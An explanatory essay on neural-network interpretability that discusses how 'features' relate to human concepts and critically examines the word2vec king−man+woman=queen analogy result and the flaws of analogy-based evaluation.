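# Why features in neural networks need not match human concepts, and what word-vector arithmetic shows

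## What a feature is, what a concept is, and when the two match

A neural network, such as an image classifier or a chatbot, is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It runs on a large set of numbers that training has adjusted, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. During training, the network comes to encode properties of its inputs, such as the presence of a curve in a picture or the gender of a word. Researchers call these properties features. Those who work in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, disagree about how closely features match the categories people think with. Some expect a capable network to learn categories such as wheels, faces and gender much as people do, while others expect it to rely largely on properties that nobody has a word for. The best-known result on the subject is that subtracting the word vector for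 "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

Much of the disagreement arises because different authors define "feature" and "concept" in incompatible ways. Defining the two words requires a little arithmetic first.

### Units, vectors and training

A neural network consists of units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit has the weights 2 and −1 and receives the inputs 3 and 1. The sum is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. The ReLU, a common function, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 5. With the inputs 1 and 4, the sum would be −2 and the activation 0.

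The activations of one layer form a vector, which is a list of numbers. Two units with activations 3 and 4 give the vector (3, 4), which we can picture as an arrow from the origin to that point in the plane. Real layers have far more units, but the arithmetic is the same. We can compare two vectors using their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 12 + 12 = 24. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both arrows, here 5 and 5, gives the cosine similarity, 24/25 = 0.96. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

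The dot product also measures how far a vector extends along a direction. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has length one. Its dot product with the vector (3, 4) is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and its dot product with (4, −3) is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. If some property of the input varies along that direction, the first input has a lot of it and the second has none. A direction generally mixes several units, but it corresponds to a single unit when all its entries but one are zero.

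Training sets a network's weights. The network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss turns the error into a number, and gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller. Take a network with one weight, w = 1, that multiplies its input. For the input 2 the right answer is 6, but the prediction is 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is −16, so w should rise. A step of one tenth of the slope takes w to 2.6, the prediction to 5.2 and the squared error down to 0.64. Training a large network repeats this with billions of weights and a great many examples, using only inputs, right answers and errors.

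### Competing definitions of "feature"

The definitions differ on how many features to count in one unit of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that the unit activates on cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. They searched for images that activate it most strongly and found the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

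On the broadest definition, a feature is any function of the input. The unit's activation is a function of the picture, so it counts as one feature, "cat face or car front or cat leg". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider this definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* but set it aside because it treats "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" as features just as much as "cat" and "car". The simple properties recur in separately trained networks, whereas the sums and differences look like mixtures of something more basic.

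Another definition requires a feature to be a property that people can understand. By this definition, the unit is related to three features, and its own activation pattern is not one of them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines features this way, as interpretable properties or characteristics that neurons encode. Elhage and colleagues object that AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might discover a chemical structure that helps with the prediction but that people don't understand at first. They think it would be odd to refuse to call the structure a feature just because people don't yet understand it. The definition also rules out features beyond human understanding, when whether such features exist should be settled by experiment.

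Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit. If a bigger classifier has one unit for cat faces and another for car fronts, then those are two features, and the mixed unit in InceptionV1 combines them because that network has too few units to represent each separately. Elhage and colleagues concede that the definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, since what counts as a feature in one network depends on what another network does, possibly one that nobody has trained.

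Many researchers would rather define features as the steps of the network's computation, like the variables in a program. Whether a unit's mixture of cat faces and car fronts counts as a feature then depends on how later layers use the unit's activation. If they combine it with the activations of other units to tell cats from cars, the computation handles cat faces and car fronts separately. If some later unit uses the activation on its own, the mixture is itself a step. The problem with this definition is that one network may have several good descriptions. For example, a network that sorts red and blue, round and square objects can be described with two variables, colour and shape, or with four, one for each combination of colour and shape, and both descriptions may predict its behaviour equally well.

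Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, concedes that satisfying formal definitions are elusive. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions and components of circuits (small subnetworks that account for a behaviour) among the things called features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

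A second confusion is easier to resolve. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that "feature" sometimes means a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher, notes that both Olah and colleagues and Elhage and colleagues switch between these senses. The remedy in both cases is an old distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle, which is whatever inside the system does the representing, and the content, which is what it represents. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content.

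From here on, a feature is a property of the input that a network encodes internally and uses in its computation. "Feature" refers to the property itself, and "unit" or "direction" to what encodes it. The requirement that the network use the property comes from the view of features as computational steps, and it brings some of that view's vagueness about which description of the computation is right. The definition doesn't require that anyone be able to understand the property.

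By this standard the InceptionV1 unit probably helps to carry three features, though the philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben doubts even that. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), he notes that the images found by such a search change with the starting point and the settings, and that people looking at them are biased towards seeing familiar things. He also notes that an image doesn't show what the unit does for the final classification, so we can't learn from the images whether the classifier would get worse at cats without the unit.

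Some of the technical literature uses "concept" and "feature" differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), nearly reverses the two meanings. It defines a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not it has a natural human description, and introduces a feature as a representation inside the model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept.

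### Human concepts, representation and match

Philosophers have long argued about what concepts are. Freiesleben sidesteps the argument by describing what concepts do. They sort things. For example, the Munich and London systems both fall under "metro", and a bus does not. Concepts also let people perform tasks. A child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen. She may have learned it only in part, say for positive numbers but not negative ones.

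Freiesleben defines a *human* concept as one that at least one human being uses and can communicate about effectively, so a category known to only a handful of chemists qualifies. The set of human concepts also changes over time. A hundred years ago it did not include "smartphone", and Freiesleben supposes that people 100,000 years ago had rich concepts of hunting that nobody now understands. Whether a feature falls outside human concepts can therefore depend on the date.

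He then gives two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the model's output. The conditions also apply outside neural networks. In Newton's law of gravitation, the variable m represents mass because the law predicts a stronger pull when m is larger. For a language model, Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and where raising or lowering its activation shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Changing an activation to see how the output changes is called an intervention.

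Why both conditions? Activity alone can mislead because concepts overlap in the test data. Freiesleben imagines a set of pictures in which the basketballs happen to be the only orange objects. A direction that lines up perfectly with the basketball pictures could then stand for "orange". And a unit can be active on all the right cases while the output hardly depends on it: he cites work in which researchers removed apparently meaningful neurons and saw little or no effect on performance. (Such a null result has two readings. The unit may have been idle, or other units may carry the same property and make up for the loss.)

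A part of a network can represent a concept, and the feature that the part carries can match that concept. A feature matches a concept when it is active on the cases the concept applies to and plays the same role in the network's output as the concept would. Matching comes in degrees, as does learning a concept.

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 come about as close to matching a human concept as any example in vision. These are a family of units in an early layer, each for a different orientation, that activate on curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves and found that the units activate near their own orientation and only weakly, if at all, on straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a picture, one unit's activation gradually fell and the next unit took over. Later units for circles and spirals draw on the curve units as one would expect,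 and when the researchers set the weights for a curve detector by hand, it behaved much like the learned one. The units therefore match the concept well both in when they activate and in the role they play, although the researchers inferred the role from the weights and did not test it by removing the units. The match is still imperfect, because the units are slightly more active when short perpendicular lines run along the curve and when its two sides differ in colour, neither of which is part of the human concept of a curve.

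### Four kinds of mismatch

Writers who hold that networks "don't use our concepts" may have any of several quite different situations in mind.

A unit that mixes several concepts, as the cat-and-car unit does, is called polysemantic. The unit doesn't match a single human concept, but the features it helps represent, cat faces and car fronts, may each be ordinary. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has units by giving each feature its own direction. A network full of polysemantic units could therefore have only familiar features, so these units by themselves are weak evidence for features that match no human concept.

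A feature may also cover different cases from the nearest concept. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a feature for "begins with e" that is active on every such word except "elephant". This can happen with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Training favours using few entries, so the entry for the animal may absorb the information about the initial letter, and "elephant" then needs one entry instead of two. An odd boundary may therefore come from the autoencoder and not from the network under study. A label such as "begins with e" hides these exceptions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), whose title gives another example, warns that being able to label a feature does not show that people reason with that concept, or that the label captures what the feature does in the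 computation.

Other features respond to properties that people could understand but do not use. InceptionV1 has units that activate where one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other has smooth, blurry texture. Olah and colleagues, who call them high-low frequency detectors, had not anticipated them and found them confusing at first but simple in retrospect. The units appear to help find the edges of objects in front of an out-of-focus background. By Freiesleben's definition, the property they detect arguably became a human concept when the researchers described it and began to discuss it with each other.

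A network can also use human concepts in a role people rarely give them. To add 9 and 5 on a twelve-hour clock, a person takes the sum, 14, and subtracts 12 to get 2. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned this kind of addition using a Fourier transform strategy. It encoded the numbers as sines and cosines, in effect as positions on a circle, and combined those. Hardly anyone adds that way, and the researchers worked out the method only after the network had learned it.

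Finally, a feature may be one that nobody can put into words. The usual candidates come from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in a way that makes a network fail. In a well-known case, adding noise too faint for people to see changes a classifier's label for a picture from "panda" to "gibbon". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes such failures to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that are "highly predictive, yet brittle" and incomprehensible to humans.

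Freiesleben treats it as an open question whether people could come to understand the non-human concepts that networks learn. His example is the texture typical of sweaters, which is easy to put into words, so it would be a concept people don't use rather than one they can't understand. Failure to describe a feature shows only that the attempts so far have failed. For a while, nobody would have been able to describe the high-low frequency detectors either.

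### "Need not match" and "do not match"

To say that features need not match human concepts is to say that training does not require them to match. The claim that they do not match is about the networks training has produced, so it needs different evidence.

In ordinary training, the loss measures the error of the predictions and contains no term for whether the internal features resemble human concepts. That alone does not prove that the features can differ from those concepts, because some tasks might be impossible to do well without them. There must also be other ways to get a good score. Freiesleben gives the example of telling sweaters from shoes. A network could use the shape of the garment, which defines the class, or pleats and shoelaces, which people also use as cues. It could also use the texture of the knitting, which people mostly ignore, or an accident of the dataset, such as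 the background of the photographs. When two of these cues predict the label equally well, the loss is the same whether or not the network uses the one that people would choose.

Some researchers depart from ordinary training by building human concepts into it. A concept bottleneck model has to pass its information through a set of concepts that people have defined in advance, typically with labelled examples of each, so matching those concepts is part of what its training requires.

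The second claim can only come from looking inside trained networks, because a network may match human concepts closely even if nothing requires it to. Olah and colleagues, who say they have spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, believe that the typical neuron, or at least the typical direction, is understandable. Freiesleben speculates that, for pure prediction, there are probably many more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do. These views conflict less than they seem to. High-low frequency detectors support both, because people can understand the concept but were not already using it.

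One clear mismatch between a feature and a human concept, in a network that performs well, is enough to show that features need not match concepts. A clear match, such as the gender difference in the king and queen sum, is consistent with that claim and refutes only the extreme view that features never match. Showing that features mostly match, or mostly don't, requires counting matches in a fair sample. Published examples are not a fair sample, because *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* cautions that the features in prominent demonstrations may not be representative of the rest, many of which are hard to interpret.

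## The king and queen result in word vectors

The king and queen result comes from *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, a short paper by three Microsoft researchers (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013). They took a network trained to predict the next word of a text and examined the numbers it used to represent each word. The network had not been trained on analogies, and its makers had given it no information about grammar or meaning.

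### How a word gets a vector

A network does arithmetic, so words must enter it as numbers. This one had a vocabulary of about 82,000 words, and each word entered as a list of 82,000 numbers, all zero except for a 1 at that word's place in the vocabulary. This coding contains no information about meaning, since "king" differs from "queen" exactly as much as from "gearbox".

The network then multiplies this list by a grid of weights, U, which has one column per word. Because all the entries but one are zero, the multiplication picks out the column for that word. For example, a vocabulary of three words might have the columns (0.2, 0.7), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6). The second word enters as (0, 1, 0), and the result is its column, (0.9, 0.1), which is the word's vector.

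What happens next makes the network "recurrent". It combines the word's vector with its own activations from the previous step, which serve as a running summary of the sentence so far:

s(t) = f(U·w(t) + W·s(t−1))

y(t) = g(V·s(t))

Here w(t) is the coded word at step t, s(t) is the new summary, and U, W and V are grids of weights. The function f squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and g turns the final scores into probabilities that add up to 1, one for each word in the vocabulary. Training uses gradient descent to adjust U and the other weights to raise the probability of the word that comes next, so a word's vector ends up as whatever list of numbers helped with prediction.

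A network benefits from giving similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. If "king" and "queen" both tend to come before "ruled" and "died", a network with similar vectors for the two can apply what it learns from a sentence about a king to sentences about queens. Older language models, which counted sequences of words, could not do this because they treated every word as a separate item. We would therefore expect "king" to lie near "queen", but it is less obvious that the *difference* between them should resemble the difference between "man" and "woman".

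### The offset method

Mikolov and colleagues found that such differences, or offsets, were roughly constant for a given relation. Subtracting the vector for "apples" from the one for "apple" gave about the same result as subtracting "cars" from "car", or "families" from "family". If that holds generally, one can answer questions of the form "a is to b as c is to ?" by adding the offset from a to b to the vector for c.

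The method starts by scaling every word vector to length one. It then computes

y = x_b − x_a + x_c

where x_a, x_b and x_c are the vectors of the three given words. There will almost never be a word exactly at y, so the last step is to compute the cosine similarity between y and the words in the vocabulary and return the word with the greatest. For "man is to woman as king is to ?", y is woman − man + king, which is the famous sum in a different order.

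An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that vectors had only three coordinates, for being a person, being royal and being female:

- man = (2, 0, 0)
- woman = (2, 0, 1)
- king = (2, 3, 0)
- queen = (2, 3, 1)

Then king − man + woman = (2 − 2 + 2, 3 − 0 + 0, 0 − 0 + 1) = (2, 3, 1), which is queen. Subtracting "man" removes the person coordinate and leaves the royal one. Adding "woman" restores the person coordinate and adds the female one.

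The example omits the scaling to length one. With scaling, the sum no longer exactly equals the vector for queen, but queen is still the nearest of the four words, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.90 for king. The unscaled sum is exact only because the invented offset from man to woman, (0, 0, 1), is also the offset from king to queen. In real word vectors, these two offsets are only approximately equal.

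The hundreds of coordinates in a trained word vector also have no labels, and no single one has to represent "royal" or "female." If the model encodes gender, it may do so along a direction that combines many coordinates. The offset method works just as well in that case because using it doesn't require knowing which coordinates are involved.

### The first experiment

To test the method, Mikolov and colleagues trained their networks on 320 million words of broadcast news. They made vectors with 80, 320 and 640 coordinates, plus a set with 1,600 that combined several systems.

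They generated 8,000 analogy questions about English grammar, a thousand for each of eight types. The questions covered forms of adjectives (good, better, best), singular and plural nouns, possessives such as "city's", and verb forms such as "see", "saw" and "sees". They took 100 frequent words from each of four categories in newspaper text and randomly matched each word with five others from its category. A typical question is "see is to saw as return is to ?".

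With the 1,600-coordinate vectors, 39.6% of the answers to these questions were correct. The best vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older method that derives word vectors from counts of which words occur in which documents, scored 16.5% when trained on the same text. Both figures are far above the small fraction of one percent expected from guessing, since each answer has to be one particular word out of tens of thousands.

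Much of the network's lead came from its larger vectors. Its 80-coordinate vectors scored 16.2%, slightly below the best result for latent semantic analysis, while its 640-coordinate vectors scored 34.7%. Latent semantic analysis, by contrast, did best at 320 coordinates and fell to 11.3% at 640. Scores also varied by part of speech. The network's largest vectors scored 62.2% on verb questions but only 29.2% on noun questions and 23.9% on adjective questions.

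A second experiment, on meaning, used a task from SemEval-2012, a public competition for language-processing systems. The test portion has 69 relations, each with three or four model pairs, such as clothing and shirt for the relation between a collective noun and one of its members. The system ranks other pairs, such as dish and bowl, by how well they fit the relation. Both words of each pair are given, so the system doesn't need to search for the fourth word. Each pair's score is the cosine similarity between the computed vector y and the vector of the actual fourth word, averaged over the model pairs.

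On this task, the largest vectors reached an average rank correlation of 0.275 with the reference ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The best earlier system reached 0.230. So the offset method beat systems designed for the task, which is impressive because its vectors were a by-product of next-word prediction, but the correlation is still weak.

The figure of almost 40% in the paper's abstract covers plurals, comparatives and verb endings. None of the eight question types involves gender. Readers can easily assume the figure covers it, because the abstract first gives "King − Man + Woman" as its example. For the gender relation, the paper gives only that sum and a diagram with three word pairs, and no success rate.

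### Word2vec and its training task

Mikolov moved to Google, and in the same year he and his colleagues there released word2vec, a program that produces word vectors much more quickly. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) reasoned that most of the computing time went into the network's hidden layer, which holds the running summary, so they removed it. The simpler network was less suited to modelling whole sentences, but it could train on far more text.

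Word2vec has two versions. The continuous bag-of-words model averages the vectors of the surrounding words and uses the average to predict the middle word. Skip-gram uses the middle word to predict each of its neighbours. For example, given "the old queen wore a crown", skip-gram takes "queen" as its input and is trained to give high probabilities to "old", "wore" and "crown".

Each word now has two vectors, one for when it is the input and another for when it is a word to be predicted. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, give the probability of finding the word o near the input word i as

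p(o | i) = exp(v′_o · v_i) / Σ_w exp(v′_w · v_i)

where v_i is the input vector of i, v′_o is the output vector of o, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A large dot product means a high probability. Computing that sum for every training example is slow, because a vocabulary can have millions of words, so the paper proposes a cheaper task, negative sampling. The model sees a real pair from the text along with a few pairs made with randomly drawn words, and it learns to tell them apart.

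Suppose that the dot product for "queen" and "crown" is 2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns this into a probability of 0.88 that the pair is real. For "queen" and a randomly drawn word, "gearbox", a dot product of −1 gives 0.27. Training raises the first probability and lowers the second by moving the vector for "queen" towards the output vector of "crown" and away from that of "gearbox". It repeats this for every pair in the text.

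Goldberg and Levy (2014) found the original description of word2vec "somewhat cryptic". Their paper, *word2vec Explained*, restates the objective in terms of the set of all word and context pairs extracted from the text. These pairs leave out sentence structure and word order, so whatever the vectors encode about gender has to come from which words appear near which others. Later explanations, such as *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025), start from this point.

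### A larger test set

Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec with a much larger analogy test of 19,544 questions. They listed word pairs by hand, then formed questions by combining pairs that share a relation. For example, they made about 2,500 questions from 68 large American cities and their states. Of the fourteen relations, nine are grammatical and five concern meaning. One of those five is gender, with pairs such as brother and sister or grandson and granddaughter.

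An answer is correct only if the nearest word is exactly the expected one, so a synonym counts as wrong. The search also leaves out the three words in the question, which greatly affects what the scores mean.

Four kinds of model, all with 640 coordinates and trained on the same 320 million words, gave these results:

| Model | Meaning questions correct | Grammar questions correct |
|---|---|---|
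| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward network | 23% | 53% |
| Continuous bag-of-words | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

The first row shows the kind of network behind the original king and queen example, which answered only 9% of the questions about meaning correctly. That score isn't much evidence about gender in particular. *Word2Vec* (Church, 2016) counts 8,869 meaning questions, of which only 506 are about gender and 7,497 match a city to its country or state. A network could score 9% overall because it gets most of the city questions wrong.

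Accuracy improved with more text. Skip-gram's accuracy was 66.1% on the meaning questions and 65.1% on the grammar questions when it was trained on six billion words of news with 1,000 coordinates. By the end of the year, *Learning Representations of Text using Neural Networks* (Mikolov, 2013) reported 72% for a bag-of-words model.

Google also published a set of vectors trained on about 100 billion words of news, with 300 coordinates for each of three million words and phrases. Church ran the test on these vectors and listed the results by relation. The success rate was 85% for gender and 91% for comparatives such as young and younger, but only 43% for opposites such as sure and unsure, 35% for currencies and 29% for turning adjectives into adverbs.

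Church also printed the ten nearest words for the king and queen question. "Queen" comes first, with a similarity of 0.71, followed by "monarch" (0.62), "princess" (0.59), "crown prince" (0.55) and "prince" (0.54). "Kings" and "sultan" appear further down. Church counts only two of the ten as both female and singular. He marks "queen consort" as male, which must be a slip, but even after correcting it, most of the list has the wrong gender or number. The sum reliably produces words for royalty. It reflects gender less reliably, though well enough to rank the right word first.

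### How researchers read the result

Google's *Learning the meaning behind words* (2013), which announced word2vec, used capital cities as its example. In a two-dimensional plot of the vectors, similar countries lie near each other, and the lines from each country to its capital run roughly parallel. Google found it most interesting that the model learned this without labels, writing that "we didn't provide any supervised information before or during training".

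The same holds for gender. Nobody had labeled "king" as male or "queen" as female, and no term in the loss rewarded parallel offsets, yet a slide in Mikolov's talk shows nine pairs with broadly similar offsets, including actor and actress, landlord and landlady, bull and cow, and "he" and "she". The plot probably makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. It shows the two directions along which the chosen words differ most, and because those words are male and female pairs, one of the directions is likely to be related to gender.

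A small experiment in the first word2vec paper gives better evidence that the offsets are shared, but only roughly. When Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using a single one, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points. This would be expected if each pair's offset has a common part and a part specific to the pair. The offset from king to queen, for instance, may also reflect that the two words appear in different stories, and averaging over other pairs would dilute that effect.

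Mikolov and colleagues suggest that non-linear models also favour a linear structure, because vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, get much better at the analogy test as the training data grows. This is their reply to their own objection that the regularity might be an artefact of word2vec's simplicity, since skip-gram computes its scores with dot products, which may be why its vectors suit addition and subtraction. The idea of linear structure has since become a general hypothesis that neural networks represent properties as directions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists the man and woman offset among the early evidence for it.

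Gender is a feature in the full sense here only if the model uses it as well as encoding it. Skip-gram's scoring rule gives a simple reason to think that it does. The model scores a neighbouring word such as "her" by taking the dot product of that word's output vector v′ with the input word's vector v. Adding an offset d to v adds v′·d to the score, whatever the input word is. If the shared offset raises the score of "her" for "man", it therefore raises it by the same amount for "king". However, the 2013 papers tested the offsets by looking up the nearest words and did not check whether predictions changed in this way.

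The model learned the gender distinction without supervision, in that nobody had labelled the words, but its training text was full of clues to gender because people write "he" of kings and "she" of queens. The model had to learn that the same distinction runs through thousands of words, but English speakers were already making that distinction. The test questions also came from people. Mikolov and colleagues started with relations they could name and wrote down pairs for each, so a regular offset that nobody has a name for could not have affected the score.

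## What the analogy test measures

When a program looks for the word nearest to king − man + woman, it skips "king", "man" and "woman", as a person solving the analogy would. Without this rule, the nearest word is usually one of those three, most often the starting word, "king". The high word2vec scores depend on the rule, so they are weaker evidence of regular offsets than they seem.

### How "king" can beat "queen"

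The earlier example with invented vectors made the offset from man to woman identical to the offset from king to queen. Suppose that the two offsets only partly agree. The first three coordinates again stand for being a person, being royal and being female, and a fourth covers whatever else sets the word "queen" apart:

- man = (2, 0, 0, 0)
- woman = (2, 0, 1, 0)
- king = (2, 3, 0, 0)
- queen = (2, 3, 0.5, 1)

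The sum king − man + woman is (2, 3, 1, 0). Its cosine similarity is 0.964 with king and 0.956 with queen, so the program returns "queen" only because it skips "king". The offset from man to woman is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the one from king to queen is (0, 0, 0.5, 1). Their cosine similarity is only 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. The test would count "queen" as correct, just as if the offsets were identical.

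If the vectors were first scaled to length one, "queen" would score slightly higher than "king", 0.92 to 0.90. The example therefore shows that "king" can score highest, but not how often it does.

Real word vectors do contain something like the fourth coordinate. *ICA Lens* (2026) splits the word vectors of Qwen 3.5 2B, a small language model, using independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating a mixture into independent parts. "King" and "queen" share a component labelled "Royal". "Queen" also has strong components for "Woman", "Female" and the letter Q, while "king" has one for the letter K. The offset from king to queen therefore includes a change of spelling that the offset from man to woman lacks.

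### Answering without the offset

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the word2vec test questions on skip-gram vectors made from web pages and Wikipedia, and let the program return any word. The nearest word to the sum was the starting word in 93% of cases and the second word of the example pair ("woman" in the king and queen question) in another 5%. All other words, including the right answers, made up the remaining 2% or so.

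He then restored the exclusion rule and tried methods that ignore or reverse part of the analogy. The simplest ignores the example pair and returns the nearest neighbour of the starting word. Another adds "woman" to "king" without subtracting "man". A third deliberately subtracts the offset from "man" to "woman" instead of adding it.

If the offset leads to the right answer, methods that ignore or reverse it should fail. But for plurals, the nearest neighbour of the singular noun was the correct plural in 70% of cases, and reversing the offset still gave the correct plural in 45%. A good score on plurals may therefore mean only that singular and plural forms, such as "banana" and "bananas", lie close together.

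The full method still beat all of these alternatives. With vectors based on a window of five words on either side, it scored 60% overall, against 31% for the version that doesn't subtract "man" and 24% for the nearest neighbour. With a window of two words, the full method scored 53% and the nearest neighbour 11%. The two-word vectors gave better evidence of consistent offsets, because the full method beat the nearest neighbour by 42 points rather than 36. Choosing between the two sets by test score would still favour the five-word vectors.

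Linzen also reversed the questions. If the offset from Athens to Greece is parallel to the offset from Paris to France, the reverse offsets are parallel too, so the direction of the question shouldn't matter. But accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. It fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states. The cities are a special case because many of them share a state, while each well-known capital has its own country. Across the categories, the changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the nearest-neighbour method. The score thus depends heavily on which words lie near the starting word.

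### Ten ways to ask for "remarry"

The word2vec questions cover only fourteen relations, and fairly easy ones. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a harder collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations, in four groups of ten:

- inflection, such as student and students
- word formation, such as bake and baker
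- dictionary relations, such as the synonyms sofa and couch
- encyclopaedic facts, such as Athens and Greece

Pairs like actor and actress belong to the encyclopaedic group.

When Rogers and colleagues allowed the question words as answers, the starting word was again the most likely result. When the question words were excluded, accuracy fell steadily as the distance between the starting word and the right answer grew. This limits how well any set of vectors can score, because a word has a plural, synonyms, an opposite, a typical colour and hundreds of other relations, and the related words cannot all be its nearest neighbours. Scores are higher for relations that happen to join close neighbours.

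Besides distance, the result depends on which word pair supplies the offset. In a small experiment with the prefix "re-", Rogers and colleagues asked for "remarry" ten times, starting from "marry" but taking the offset from a different pair each time, such as tell and retell. Only apply and reapply produced "remarry". The other nine pairs produced "fiancée", "betrothed", "eloped", "marries" or "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same every time, so the offsets must have differed. Some misses were narrow. With invest and reinvest, "marries" scored 0.59 and "remarry" scored 0.57.

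Rogers and colleagues don't attribute this only to poor training text. They argue that even in an ideal text, there is no reason for "retell" to differ from "tell" in exactly the way "remarry" differs from "marry". Offsets also reflect a word's other meanings. "Queen" is also the name of a rock band, so its offset from "king" cannot consist of gender alone.

LRCos, a method Drozd and two colleagues had published the year before, trains a classifier on examples of the wanted class, such as "sister", "wife" and "woman". It then looks for a word that is close to "king" and also belongs to that class. On BATS it was much more accurate than the offset method, and it did just as well when the question words were allowed as answers. It needs labelled examples of women, so it is a weaker demonstration of unsupervised learning than the king and queen sum. But it shows that the vectors can contain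 information about a class of words even when an offset taken from a single word pair fails to find it.

### The doctor and the nurse

In some analogies, the right answer is one of the question words. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to ?", where the answer is "white", but the program has to skip that word.

The same thing happened in research on gender bias, with more serious consequences. Researchers had presented analogies such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as evidence that word vectors absorb stereotypes. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the unbiased answer is arguably "doctor", and that the standard program could never have returned it, whatever the vectors were like.

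Nissim and colleagues changed the program to allow the question words and repeated the best-known queries on Google's news vectors:

| Query | Standard rule | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to ? | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The pair "he" and "she" gave "nurse", while the pair "man" and "woman" gave "gynecologist", which may reflect the gender of a gynecologist's patients more than the gender of the doctor.

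The right-hand column does not prove that the vectors are free of bias. Letting the program answer with a word from the question also cut accuracy on the ordinary word2vec questions from 74% to 21%, mostly because it now answered that man is to king as woman is to *king*. The method returns the starting word for royalty as readily as for doctors, so its answers are weak evidence about either. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors encode human biases, which other methods detect, and conclude only that analogies are a poor way to look for them.

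Selective reporting is another problem. Nissim and colleagues describe a paper on racial bias in which the researchers accidentally entered a query the wrong way round and still found an answer among the top results that seemed to support their hypothesis. After the researchers corrected the query, several of the answers they reported were not the top result, and one ranked about 7,000th on average.

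### Taking the score apart

The studies so far show that the test can give the right answer for the wrong reason, but they don't establish whether regular offsets exist. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the two questions by breaking the score into parts.

Write s for the starting word (king) and t for the target (queen). Let d be the borrowed offset, woman − man, and e the true offset, queen − king, so that t = s + e. The program compares the sum s + d with each candidate word. Leaving aside the division by the vectors' lengths, its score for the target is

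(s + d)·t = s·t + d·t = s·t + d·e + d·s

The term s·t is the within-pair similarity, which is large whenever king and queen are alike for any reason. The offset similarity, d·e, is the only one of the three terms that directly compares the two offsets. The remaining term, d·s, is the same for every candidate, so it cannot help identify the right one.

In the four-coordinate example, the within-pair similarity is 13, the offset similarity is 0.5 and the remainder is 0, so "queen" scores 13.5, while "king" itself scores 13. But the vector for "queen" is slightly longer than the one for "king" (3.77 against 3.61), and dividing each score by the vector's length puts "king" ahead.

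Fournier and colleagues computed the averages for all forty BATS relations with Google's news vectors. Within-pair similarity was large compared with the other terms. Offset similarity was positive for every relation but almost always smaller. A test dominated by within-pair similarity mostly measures whether Paris is similar to France, rather than whether the vectors encode "capital of".

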